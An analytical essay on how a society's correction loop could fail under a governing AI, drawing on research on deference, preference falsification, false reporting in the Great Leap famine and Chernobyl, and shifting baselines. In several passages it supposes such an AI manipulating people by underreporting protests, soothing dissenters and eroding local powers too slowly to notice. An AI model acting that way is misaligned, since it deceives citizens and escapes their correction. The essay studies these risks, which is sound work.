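A large country could poll enough people in every row but the last, as long as their errors stayed independent. In the last row people are right only 50 per cent of the time, so they are guessing and the poll is useless.

Mitchell and colleagues review studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost skills. They also describe a feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve plans without reading them properly, developers count the approvals as successes, and training then favours confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careful reading even less likely.

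This is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites is early or self-reported. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. That seems right about agents, but deferring to a governing AI on yes-or-no questions is closer to using a search engine, so the objection has more force there.

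### Recording judgements before the AI speaks

The simplest remedy is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's answer, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for supervisors of AI. The idea is very old. According to the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the Talmud says that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior so that junior judges could not simply follow their elders. Some courts, such as those of the US Navy, still do something similar.

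In Maria's society, officials could put each major question to a random sample of citizens, seal their answers, and then publish them next to the AI's. The government could keep following the AI in the meantime, so it would lose no accuracy. If most of the sample disagreed with the AI on a question, an inquiry would examine it.

The sealed answers would also be useful when nobody knew who was right. Even if the AI were perfect, citizens who were 70 per cent accurate would disagree with it 30 per cent of the time. If disagreement fell to 10 per cent, either they had become much better judges or they had stopped judging independently. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for such a fall among supervisors and planting known errors to see whether anyone catches them, though a government could hardly plant errors in real decisions.

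One difficulty is that someone who knows she will follow the AI anyway has little reason to think hard about her sealed answer. The 2021 review notes that people copy others more when information is harder to get. Officials could pay the sample for its time, but they could pay for accuracy only on questions whose answers eventually turn up. Many decisions also aren't yes-or-no questions, and if the AI chose which questions to put to the sample, the sample might never see the ones the AI gets wrong. People may also dislike the exercise. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely on the AI too much, so voters might well abolish the sample as a waste of money.

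The record also has to start early, because a citizen who went to the AI's schools might repeat in her sealed answer what she learned there. Disagreement would then fall well below 30 per cent, and officials would have to decide whether the schools had made people wiser or had taught them the AI's mistakes. They could check answers about floods against what the river did, but they would have no such direct check for questions of value.

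## Private dissent behind public agreement

Maria drops her first opinion because she trusts the AI's judgement more than her own. Carla, the Flint city employee, still minds the lead in the water but keeps quiet. The economist Timur Kuran's theory about people like Carla explains how a whole country can seem to support something that most of its people dislike.

### What people want and what they say

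Kuran calls the view a person would express without social pressure her private preference, and the view she conveys to others her public preference. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his 1995 book, which defines preference falsification as choosing "a public preference that differs from one's private preference". Carla would be falsifying her preference if she told her colleagues that the river water was fine, but not if she only stayed silent.

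Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, treats the choice of which side to back in public as a trade-off. The government is at 0 on a line, the opposition is at 1, and each person has a private position x between them. A person who publicly backs either side gets rewards from its supporters, which grow with their number. She also loses some integrity, and the loss grows with the distance between that side and x. She ignores her effect on who governs, because one voice among millions hardly matters.

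In the simplest version, both considerations carry equal weight and have linear effects. If a share S of the public openly backs the opposition, joining it is worth S + x to her, and backing the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). She switches sides when S + x is more than 1, so someone at x = 0.8 will speak out once more than 20 per cent of people already have.

If everyone in a country stood at 0.8, the government could have unanimous public support even though everyone privately preferred the opposition, because nobody would be willing to be the first to say so.

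### Ten people and one change of mind

That person's threshold is 20 per cent. Granovetter (1978) used thresholds to study riots, defining a person's threshold as the proportion of the group they must see join before they join too.

Kuran's best-known example has ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests alone, which makes 10 per cent. Everyone else needs to see at least 20 per cent, so the protest stops there. If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, she joins, which makes 20 per cent and brings in the third person, who brings in the fourth, and so on until everyone is protesting except the person with a threshold of 100.

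The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46, so a survey of average discontent would have shown almost no change. A low average does not guarantee a large protest either. If one person had a threshold of 0 and the other nine had thresholds of 20, the average would be 18, but protest would stop at 10 per cent.

The outcome also depends on whether people count themselves among the protesters. *COU 4*, a university exercise based on Kuran's model, has each person include herself in the total. The second person in the original group would then reach her threshold of 20 by joining, and would be indifferent between protesting and staying at home. Kuran expects revolutions to keep surprising people because no outsider could measure thresholds this precisely. In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. As late as December 1978,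 aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

People decide whether to join a protest by how large it looks, so a governing AI that ran the news could stop one without threatening anybody. If it reported only half the true turnout, the first protester would look like 5 per cent of the group, and the second person would stay at home even with her lower threshold of 10 per cent.

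### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran applied the theory to the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that by hiding their dislike of their governments, East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. In October 1989, East Germans saw television footage of large crowds and police who held back, which suggested that discontent was widespread and that protesting had become safer. Larger demonstrations followed, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

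What people said afterwards is poor evidence for this account, as Kuran recognised, because once a government has fallen, even its former supporters have reason to claim that they always opposed it. The anonymous polls that Communist parties ran before the revolutions are better evidence. The parties kept the results secret, and the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried an instruction to pollsters not to show it even to friends. The polls found far more doubt than people expressed in public, but also substantial belief in socialist institutions until that belief collapsed after 1985. So although the revolutions revealed some long-held opinions, many people had changed their minds only a few years earlier.

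In *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, Saxonberg (1999) questions how much the risks and burdens of protesting mattered in Czechoslovakia. He interviewed former student leaders and activists, and concluded that their main problem was spreading the news that police had beaten peaceful demonstrators and that the crowds were growing, while the Communist Party controlled the mass media. Factory guards often turned students away until they brought famous actors. Students showed workers videos of the violence, and a dissident telephoned Western radio stations, which broadcast the news back into the country. Saxonberg argues that many people enjoyed the demonstrations because they could finally say what they thought.

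This is compatible with thresholds, since people still had to learn that others were protesting. But it makes control of information at least as important as fear, and a governing AI would control much more information than the Czechoslovak party did.

### How surveys find hidden dissent

Researchers can sometimes recover private preferences without asking anyone to reveal them. In a list experiment, they ask people how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. A random half see a list with one extra, sensitive item.

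Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, explain the arithmetic with an American example. People said how many things on a list would anger them, such as a higher petrol tax or corporations polluting the environment, without saying which. In the South, the average count was 1.95 for the short list and 2.37 for a list that also included a black family moving in next door. Because people were assigned to the lists at random, the extra item should account for the difference of 0.42, so about 42 per cent of Southern respondents would have been angry about it.

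Frye and colleagues then used the method in Russia in January and March 2015. When interviewers asked directly, 86 and 88 per cent of people said they supported Vladimir Putin's activities. Lists of politicians with and without his name gave estimates of 79 to 81 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures imply that between 5 and 9 per cent of people were falsifying their preference.

The true figure could be higher. Someone who supported none of the politicians would reveal that she did not support Putin by answering zero, so she might say one instead. About a third of the people who saw the longer lists answered one. If all of them were lying, Putin's support would be only about 45 per cent. This would require that nobody supported only Putin among the politicians listed, which Frye and colleagues find implausible.

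The list estimate could also be lower because adding a name to a list can reduce people's counts for reasons unrelated to fear. For instance, a prominent politician might make the others look worse by comparison. The researchers checked for this by running the same test with Fidel Castro, whom Russians had little reason to praise falsely. His support was 60 per cent in direct answers and 51 per cent by list, about the same gap as for Putin. When the item added to the list was being over 55, both methods gave about 28 per cent, so the problem may be particular to lists of politicians.

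*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) concluded that Putin's ratings largely reflected what Russians thought. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues were less certain in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). Their list experiments from late 2020 to mid-2022 put his support 10 to 20 points below the polls, but tests like the Castro one again suggested that the method produced much of the gap. On balance, they thought he was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

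List experiments are also imprecise. If the number of items people report typically differs from the average by about one, a survey with 800 people in each half has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A direct question to all 1,600 would have a margin of about 2.5 points. If 5 per cent of citizens secretly minded that the AI had dropped a quarrelsome book from the syllabus, a list experiment of this size could easily miss them.

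### What a safe question cannot recover

Frye and colleagues add that biased media may still have shaped what Russians sincerely think. A list experiment cannot correct for this, because it measures people's private opinions however they came to hold them.

Carla's hidden dissent would show up in the gap between the two estimates, so researchers could still recover it as an error signal. Ben's changed values and Maria's sincere trust would leave no gap, and so no signal to recover. If a list experiment under a governing AI found no gap, that would be good evidence that people weren't afraid, but it would not show that the AI's aims were right.

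Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, objects that Kuran gives too little attention to people who conform because they trust others' judgement, as when a group at a Korean restaurant lets one person choose the dishes. He also doubts that everyone values speaking honestly. People who don't would need less pressure to hide their views, and might feel no relief in revealing them.

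### How hidden views fade

Kuran argues that when people hide their dissent, their descendants may come to have none. To conceal a preference convincingly, a person also has to misrepresent what she knows. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification. Carla might have to repeat that the water tests were fine and not mention a sick child she knows. If everyone does this, the arguments against the water disappear from public discussion, and children hear only what their parents feel safe to say.

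Ideas that were once unthinkable, meaning too shameful or dangerous to voice, may then become "unthought". *Private Truths and Public Lies*, Living Economics' short summary of the theory, gives the example of someone who may never think that women should have the same education as men because they have never heard the idea.

Historical evidence suggests that this happens slowly and incompletely. Most East European dissidents remained committed to some form of socialism until the 1980s, although they had seen its failures and were willing to criticise their governments. Kuran argues that in India, people who privately doubted the caste system kept quiet, and over many generations others came to believe sincerely in the doctrine that justified it. But low-ranked Indians have told close friends that they doubt it, and public criticism of caste grew when Indians learned about egalitarian movements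 in Europe in the nineteenth century.

Kuran expects views to fade most where people learn about a subject from others, where no open dissenters remain, and where a society is closed to outside ideas. Suppose 60 per cent of one generation privately object to something the AI does, and a third of them pass the objection on to their children. The objection then survives in 20 per cent of the children and, at the same rate, about 7 per cent of the grandchildren. If a tenth of those in each generation who never heard the objection worked it out for themselves, the share would level off at about 14 per cent. Such rediscovery is easier with direct experience, since people can find out what is wrong with brown water by drinking it, but few would rediscover the value of a referendum they had never had.

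### An AI that can infer what people think

A governing AI might not need to ask people for their private opinions, because it could estimate them from behaviour, such as which news stories people skip, which books they borrow and how their messages to friends differ from their letters to officials. It might then find dissent that no ruler had seen before and correct its mistakes sooner. In the ten-person society, it could discover that one person's change of mind would set off a mass protest, which none of the ten people knew.

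An AI that cared slightly too much about calm might not restore the referendum people wanted, because it would be easier to reassure the second person until her threshold returned to 20. The other eight would then never protest. Unless the law required the AI to publish its estimates, only the AI would know how many people had objected.

The same ability would undermine the safe ways of asking. Suppose the AI knows from a woman's other behaviour that she supports exactly two of the three ordinary politicians on a list. If she still answers "two" when a sensitive fourth name is added, she reveals that she doesn't support the fourth. Once people suspected this, they would give false answers to list experiments too, and might become careful about what they borrowed from the library or said at home. In the example of the fading objection, if one objector in ten passed it on instead of one in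 three, 6 per cent of the children and 0.6 per cent of the grandchildren would still hold it.

### Training on what people dare to say

Fear could also make the AI's estimates wrong. A system that infers opinions has to learn from examples of people whose real opinions its developers know, and such examples are hard to get under repression. Frye and colleagues point out that autocrats usually lack the free elections and open media that would show how much support they really have.

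Suppose 400 of 1,000 citizens object to a policy, but only 40 say so. Developers who train a system on people's statements will label the other 360 objectors as content. The system will learn to recognise the kind of person who speaks out, and will estimate dissent at about 4 per cent. It will pass a test on other citizens' statements, because those contain the same falsehoods. If harsher punishment then silences 30 of the 40, a newly trained system will estimate dissent at about 1 per cent, and an official comparing the two estimates might conclude that the policy had won people over. Collecting more statements from the same frightened people would not correct the error.

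A governing AI that tries to give people what they want could, without anyone intending it, learn preferences that nobody holds, because citizens praised its decisions in the hope of better treatment. It would also learn the false arguments they used to sound convincing. If it then taught those arguments in schools, children who had never needed to pretend might believe them.

The AI would need some honest answers to learn from, and it could get them through separate secret votes on particular policies. These would give it better information than a single secret vote on whether to keep the AI, in which someone who disliked its school syllabus might still vote yes because of its hospitals. Kuran notes a similar fault in elections, which make people choose between whole packages of policies, and in which all the serious candidates may take the same position on sensitive issues. Separate votes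 would also let objectors see how many others agreed with them. Like the sealed answers, these votes would have to start early, and someone other than the AI would have to run them.

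## False reports in the Great Leap famine, Soviet industry and Chernobyl

Carla won't tell her bosses about the sick child she knows, because they could sack her. Almost everyone who reports upwards in a large government is in a similar position, since the people who read the reports also decide who gets promoted. China's Great Leap famine, Soviet industrial statistics and the Chernobyl accident show how badly this can damage the reporting link of the correction loop. Ordinary citizens kept quiet too, but the worst failures were by officials, managers and engineers whose job was to report.

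### How inflated harvests emptied the granaries

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise China's farm and industrial output quickly. The state already controlled the country's food. According to *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), the government had banned private grain stores and markets, fed peasants in communal kitchens and stopped them from moving away.

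County officials competed to announce record harvests, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, printed hundreds of articles celebrating the harvests. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites an estimate that officials overstated national grain output by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959.

The exaggeration was deadly because the state used reported harvests to decide how much grain to take. It told officials to collect 80 to 90 per cent of any surplus. Suppose a county grows 100 tonnes and needs 80 for food and seed. At a rate of 85 per cent, the state takes 17 tonnes and the county keeps 83. If officials report 188 tonnes, the surplus appears to be 108, so the quota rises to about 92 and the county keeps 8. Real collections rose far less than this, but the state still took 40 per cent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, while output fell by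 13 per cent, so its share of the harvest grew by about 60 per cent.

Villagers knew how small the harvest was, and so did the officials who had exaggerated it. When officials could not find the grain they had reported, they accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes, detained heads of households and withheld rations. Meng and colleagues note that some local leaders had handed over grain partly from fear and partly because they trusted the government to send food if they ran short. The government had done so in earlier years, so their trust was reasonable, like Maria's trust in an AI with a good record.

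Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, did warn the centre, criticising the Leap at a party meeting at Lushan in July 1959 and in a letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, treated it as a political attack and removed Peng from his post, and the party began a new campaign against people who shared his doubts. Many other leaders did not believe that harvests had fallen or that more people were dying. They argued that if this was true, the villages must be enforcing collective farming too weakly, which made worse news a reason to push the same policy harder.

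The state set its 1959 quotas without regard to Peng's warning, and deaths peaked in early 1960. The government began a systematic response only that summer, and ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. It had kept exporting grain in the meantime. In a working paper, the economist Hiroyuki Kasahara and a colleague attribute 12 per cent of the excess deaths to those exports.

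Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million, partly because the government played down the deaths, so researchers have to estimate how many went unrecorded and how many people would have died anyway. Later censuses provide a check that officials in 1959 could not falsify. In the 2000 census, He and Wu found 26 per cent fewer people born in the famine years than in the years before.

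### Why the state took too much

Researchers broadly agree that the state took too much grain from the countryside, but not on why. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, blamed provincial leaders' ambition. They compared provinces by their leaders' rank in the Central Committee, a body of senior party officials. Provinces led by alternate members, who ranked below full members, had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher than those led by full members, which was associated with about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. Rank alone explained about 17 per cent of the excess death rate.

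Alternate members of the Central Committee could hope for promotion to full membership, which brought much greater privileges. Full members had less to gain, because promotion to the Politburo was in practice closed to anyone without the right revolutionary past (*Careerists and Ideologues in China's Great Leap Famine*, Abandoned Footnotes blog, 2011).

However, the editors of the *American Political Science Review* warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that this study, which the journal had published, may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. Kung and Chen told them the original data were unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) had returned to the question by comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. He found a procurement gap three times as large as the average gap. This supports the original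 claim, but it comes from one of the same researchers.

Meng and colleagues instead blame the rules. The state set each area's quota in advance from past harvests and often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so quotas relied on figures at least two years old. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tonnes of food. The planner expects one bad year in five and sets fixed quotas that would give each about 134 tonnes on average.

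| | Normal harvest | Bad harvest | Fixed quota | Left in a normal year | Left in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

In a bad year, the region with the better farmland goes hungry, although the two regions together keep just enough for both. In records from 19 provinces, death rates were likewise higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, but only during the famine. Because officials had falsified harvest reports, Meng and colleagues estimated the actual harvests from weather, land and population. They used data from 1954 to 1964 to estimate how deaths rose when harvests fell short of expectations, and concluded that inflexible quotas explain 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths.

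The two studies disagree about whether honest officials could have prevented the famine. Less ambitious leaders would have taken less grain if ambition was the main cause, but if the quotas were the main cause, the state would have taken too much even if every official had reported honestly, because the reports arrived too late. Meng and colleagues accept that both causes could have operated, but in their data a typical difference in productivity went with a difference of 0.50 standard deviations in famine mortality, compared with 0.02 for a typical difference in a province's zeal for the Leap.

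He and Wu make a stronger case for politics, using data on about 1,400 counties. In 1957 and 1958 the party branded nearly half a million people "rightists", many of them for criticising its grain policy. Counties that had purged more people were more likely to be left with less than a minimum ration, and had higher death rates. The predicted death rate in a famine year was 26 per thousand in a county with 55 victims, roughly a lightly purged one, and 28 per thousand in a county with 226, roughly a heavily purged one. Two earlier campaigns of repression unrelated to grain policy showed no such link.

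Their evidence about lying itself is weaker. The same increase in victims made a county only about two percentage points more likely to announce a record yield in the *People's Daily* in a given year, and the estimate is barely significant. They also found that more productive counties were less likely to fall below the minimum ration during the Leap. This may not contradict Meng and colleagues, because a more productive county could lose more grain per person than a less productive one and still stay above the minimum.

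The studies also differ on how much food was left in the countryside. Meng and colleagues estimate that it kept 2,329 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest, almost three times the 804 they think necessary to prevent mass deaths. He and Wu find that the average county kept less than 165 kilograms of grain per person a year, or about 1,600 calories a day. If the lower figure is right, a general shortage mattered more, and uneven quotas less, than Meng and colleagues suggest.

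The centre also created some of the pressure to exaggerate. From 1958 it set grain yield targets for most counties, and all of these targets seem to have been unrealistically high, according to Liu and Zhou (2019) in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*. They compared neighbouring counties that had different targets because of their location, and found that the targets led to excessive grain procurement and famine.

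False reporting may also explain why the quotas were so rigid. Local leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep grain back or over-reported them to win promotion. Meng and colleagues point out that a quota fixed in advance gave officials less reason to do either. If so, the system that protected the government against false reports also kept it from adjusting quotas in response to accurate ones.

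### Padded output in Soviet industry

The famine forced a change of policy within three years, but Soviet output figures stayed wrong for decades. Planners gave each factory an output target, and managers' bonuses and careers depended on meeting it. In *Forging Success* (2011), the economic historian Mark Harrison studied archived investigations of fraud between 1943 and 1962. He treats truthfulness as something managers could adjust to satisfy their superiors, and concludes that false accounting was apparently widespread in some industries and periods.

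Padding tends to grow, because planners base the next target on the last report. Suppose a factory makes 97 units against a target of 100, its real output grows by 1 per cent a year, and planners set each new target 3 per cent above the last reported figure. A manager who always claims to have met the target must invent 3 units in the first year and almost 12 in the fifth. Superiors have little reason to object, because their own results are the sum of the reports they receive.

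Much of the overstatement didn't require anyone to miscount. A factory could change a coat slightly, call it a new model and charge more, and the value of its output would rise even if it made no more coats. In 1987 the economist Grigory Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published a recalculation that relied heavily on physical quantities. According to official Soviet statistics, national income grew about 90-fold between 1928 and 1985, or 8.2 per cent a year. Khanin and Selyunin put the growth at six- or seven-fold, or a little over 3 per cent a year. Their figures are also uncertain, since counting tonnes misses improvements in quality. Researchers have since checked other official claims of success against death rates and satellite images.

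The best-known Soviet fraud took place in Uzbekistan, which grew most of the country's cotton. As Moscow kept raising its targets in the 1970s, Uzbek officials reported cotton that nobody had picked and bribed others to confirm that it had arrived, so Moscow paid for it. A serious investigation began only after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982. In 1988 a court convicted his son-in-law of taking bribes. As a deputy interior minister, he should have helped stop the fraud.

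### What the operators at Chernobyl did not know

In November 1975 an accident damaged fuel in a reactor at the Leningrad nuclear power station. The reactor was an RBMK, the type that later exploded at Chernobyl. Specialists learned that the design could behave dangerously, but the authorities did not pass the details on to operators at other stations.

Operators slow a reactor by lowering control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In an RBMK, a section of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. If the operators had pulled a rod all the way out, lowering it again first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the power there briefly rose. Engineers observed this rise at the Ignalina station in Lithuania in 1983. The design organisation wrote to other stations and promised limits on pulling rods fully out,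 but nobody imposed them. Many specialists apparently believed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur, so fear was not the only reason that nobody acted on the warning.

The operators at Chernobyl had to keep a minimum number of control rods in the core, but nobody had told them that a safe emergency shutdown depended on it. During a test on 26 April 1986, they pulled out far too many. When they pressed the shutdown button, the reactor exploded within seconds.

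The first radiation readings were also misleading. The instruments staff had could show no more than 3.6 roentgens an hour, and managers reported this figure as if it were the true level. The station's head of civil defence had an instrument that could measure up to 200, and the reading went off the scale, but the director dismissed his warning. The level near the ruined reactor was thousands of times higher than 3.6. Early reports to Moscow said that the reactor was intact, and the authorities did not evacuate the neighbouring town of Pripyat until about 36 hours after the explosion. The Soviet government announced the accident on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

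In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules. The agency's safety advisers accepted most of this in their first report. After new Soviet investigations, they revised it in a second report in 1992, known as INSAG-7. Some of the alleged violations, such as running the reactor at low power, had not been against the rules. INSAG-7 put much more weight on the control rods and other design faults, though it still criticised the operators and found a poor safety culture in all the organisations involved. By then a Soviet court had sentenced the station's director and two senior engineers to ten years each.

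### What better sensors would not fix

A governing AI might not need frightened officials to count grain, because satellites and weighing machines could estimate a harvest within days. That would remove both the padding and the delay. In the example of the two regions and the city, a bad harvest comes to 336 tonnes. An AI that had this figure in time could give each of them 112 tonnes, and nobody would go hungry.

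A governing AI might not remove the incentives for false reports. If it worked through many smaller systems and rewarded them for meeting targets, they could learn to exaggerate their results, as Soviet managers did. Sensors also have limits, as the figure of 3.6 roentgens at Chernobyl shows. Once an instrument reaches the top of its scale, its reading stays the same however much worse things get, and anyone who doesn't know its range may mistake that reading for the true level.

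Even perfect information would not correct a planner who wanted the wrong thing. Suppose that in the bad year the planner insists on 150 tonnes for the city and for exports, leaving the two regions 186 tonnes, or 93 each, which is not enough for either. The planner has accurate, up-to-date figures and knows that people will go hungry, but has decided that the city and the exports matter more. In the real famine, false reports and priorities like these occurred together, so we cannot tell from the death toll how much harm each did.

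Accurate news can also fail to change a ruler's mind, as it did at Lushan. Mao had Peng's warning in writing, but under the party leaders' theory, bad news was a reason to enforce the policy more strictly. Similarly, an AI that valued public calm too highly might count every protest correctly but classify each one as a disturbance to soothe, even though some of the protesters were telling it that its aims were wrong.

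In all three cases, somebody in the reporting chain still knew the truth and recognised it as bad. Villagers knew they were starving, and an Uzbek official who reported nonexistent cotton knew the report was false. The cases are therefore good evidence about how reporting fails, but weak evidence that people would stop recognising a harm.

The famine and the Chernobyl explosion could not stay hidden, as a value error that leaves people fed and content could, but people could still mistake their causes. After the famine, the Chinese government blamed bad weather and corrupt local officials in propaganda campaigns, and let peasants punish local leaders. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's advisers took six years to shift much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. Citizens harmed by a governing AI's priorities might likewise blame a faulty machine or a careless local office, and the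 AI could replace either without changing its aims.

The Aral Sea, in Central Asia, comes closer to a value error. Irrigation for Soviet cotton diverted water from the rivers that fed it, and the sea began to shrink in the 1960s. Soviet planners had expected this, and some thought the cotton was worth more than the sea. Better measurements of the water level would not have changed their minds. Fishing communities on the shore disagreed but had too little power to stop them. If the planners had also been able to teach those communities' children that the water was better used for irrigation, fewer people might have disagreed.

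## Forgetting what has been lost

A child born by the Aral Sea after the water had retreated would never have seen the old shoreline, and might have thought the dry seabed was normal without planners teaching them to. People judge whether things have got worse against a baseline, the state they treat as normal. If the baseline shifts as things decline, people can stop objecting even though their values have not changed.

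In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem among experts. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured losses from there. By the time the next generation started work, stocks had fallen further, and the new scientists took that lower level as normal. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome.

People can forget what has been lost in two ways. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know what older people saw. In personal amnesia, people forget what they saw themselves and think things have always been roughly as they are now. Papworth and three colleagues argued in 2009 that researchers should not claim either kind unless the environment has changed and the changes people describe fit the biological data. Otherwise, an old fisher's stories might just be nostalgia. In Imperial College London's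 *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge from one generation* (2009), one of the team warned that time can warp memories and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

### What different generations remember

Fish populations in Mexico's Gulf of California had declined steeply over 60 years when researchers surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the young ones did. On their best day ever, the old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the young ones had on theirs. Longer careers could hardly explain a 25-fold difference, though they do give more chances of an exceptional day. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although older people still remembered them.

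Older people can remember the past more accurately than younger people, though they might still remember it as better than it was. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, looked for shifting baseline syndrome in people's knowledge of birds. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), people in the study ranked the species they recognised by how common each was at the time of the survey and when each person was 18. All age groups described the present similarly. Older people's memories of the past were closer to the biological records, even though they had to think back further.

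*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of environmental change. Of the 64 measures that had a clear direction, 55 showed older people with higher baselines than younger people. In Alaska, for example, the share who thought their water had become dirtier and scarcer was over 70 per cent lower among younger generations. But every study compared age groups at a single moment, so none could show a population's baseline falling over time. Some studies that found no difference between age groups may also have gone unpublished.

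There is also some evidence against the syndrome. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a survey of UK nature reserve managers, found that experience had no significant effect on how common managers thought birds were or ought to be. It also concluded that any effect a larger survey might find would be too small to matter much in practice. These managers may be unusual, since they probably see bird counts as part of their work. If so, good records may keep baselines from shifting.

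### How quickly people get used to the weather

People can adjust to change much faster than one generation replaces another. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States between 2014 and 2016. They compared each county's temperature in a given week with its average for that week in the 1980s, and counted how many posts mentioned the weather. Some places and seasons had warmed more than others, so they could see whether people commented less on unusual temperatures after several years of them.

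People commented less on unusual temperatures as they recurred. Unusual cold was no longer remarkable after about five years in a row. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People appeared to judge the weather by what it had been like two to eight years earlier.

Moore and colleagues also scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure. People still felt the harm after they had stopped considering it unusual, so the mood of posts about other subjects was a better error signal for the correction loop than complaints about the weather.

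These results cover only average temperatures among Twitter users, and people may find it harder to get used to floods or wildfires. Posting less about the heat also doesn't prove that someone cares less about climate change.

### A model of a moving baseline

In a simple model of how a moving baseline can hide loss, something valuable declines by 1 per cent a year. Each year people compare it with their baseline, which then moves a fifth of the way to the present level. They therefore judge the present by a level that is on average about five years old, roughly what Moore and colleagues found for weather.

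| Years since the decline began | How much is gone | How far below normal things look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 18% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 5.0% |

The apparent loss settles at the rate of decline divided by the speed of adjustment, which here is 1 per cent divided by one fifth, or 5 per cent. It stays there no matter how long the decline continues.

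Suppose a society acts only when things look at least 10 per cent worse than normal. If it lost 40 per cent of something in a single year, the loss would look that bad for nine years. If it lost the same amount over 50 years, it would never act, nor would it act on any steady decline slower than 2 per cent a year. Statistical tests can detect changes this slow, but only with records that go back far enough.

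Generational amnesia alone would hide less. If everyone kept the baseline they had at age 20 for life, and adults' ages were spread evenly from 20 to 70, the average adult would see a loss of about 21 per cent. That figure would stop growing, because the people who remembered the most would keep dying.

Real conditions vary from year to year, which makes a slow decline even harder to see. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. The United States warms greatly over this century compared with 1981 to 2010, but temperatures are only slightly above normal compared with the moving baseline, and on average 26 per cent of years seem cooler than normal.

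In the earlier toy model, complaints faded because people's values moved towards the governing AI's aims. In this model nobody's values change, so an AI could avoid complaints without persuading anyone, as long as it did its harm slowly.

### Losses without a unit

People can't count privacy, skill at self-government or the habit of arguing the way they can count fish. The idea that baselines shift for these things too is conjecture, because the evidence above is about the natural environment.

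Suppose a governing AI that values public calm slightly too much takes over 1 per cent of local councils' remaining decisions each year. After 50 years the councils have lost about 39 per cent of their decisions, but at any moment they seem to have only about 5 per cent fewer than normal. Someone could count these decisions, but it would be harder to measure how much privacy people had lost, because the state might install more cameras while keeping phone records for less time. A decline in the habit of arguing might show up as fewer contested votes and letters to newspapers, but people could also stop writing letters because they had started arguing online.

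Baselines for privacy and political participation could shift faster than those for fish. A young fisher who has never seen a large grouper would still recognise one, whereas a citizen who has never sat through a contested meeting might not know what a good one achieves. Heat also continues to worsen people's mood after they stop mentioning it, but a loss of privacy may not. However, constitutions and laws put some baselines in writing, so people can quote a right to privacy long after officials have stopped respecting it.

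Having less of something is not always worse. People may have given up some privacy for safer streets and be happy with the trade. To find out whether they have forgotten the loss or accepted it, researchers could show them a dated record of how things used to be and see whether they object.

### When people complain in every period

Shifting baselines make people complain too little, but people can also complain about a decline that never happened. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions about moral change that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said morality had declined. The share who said so did not change significantly over the 70 years, and surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

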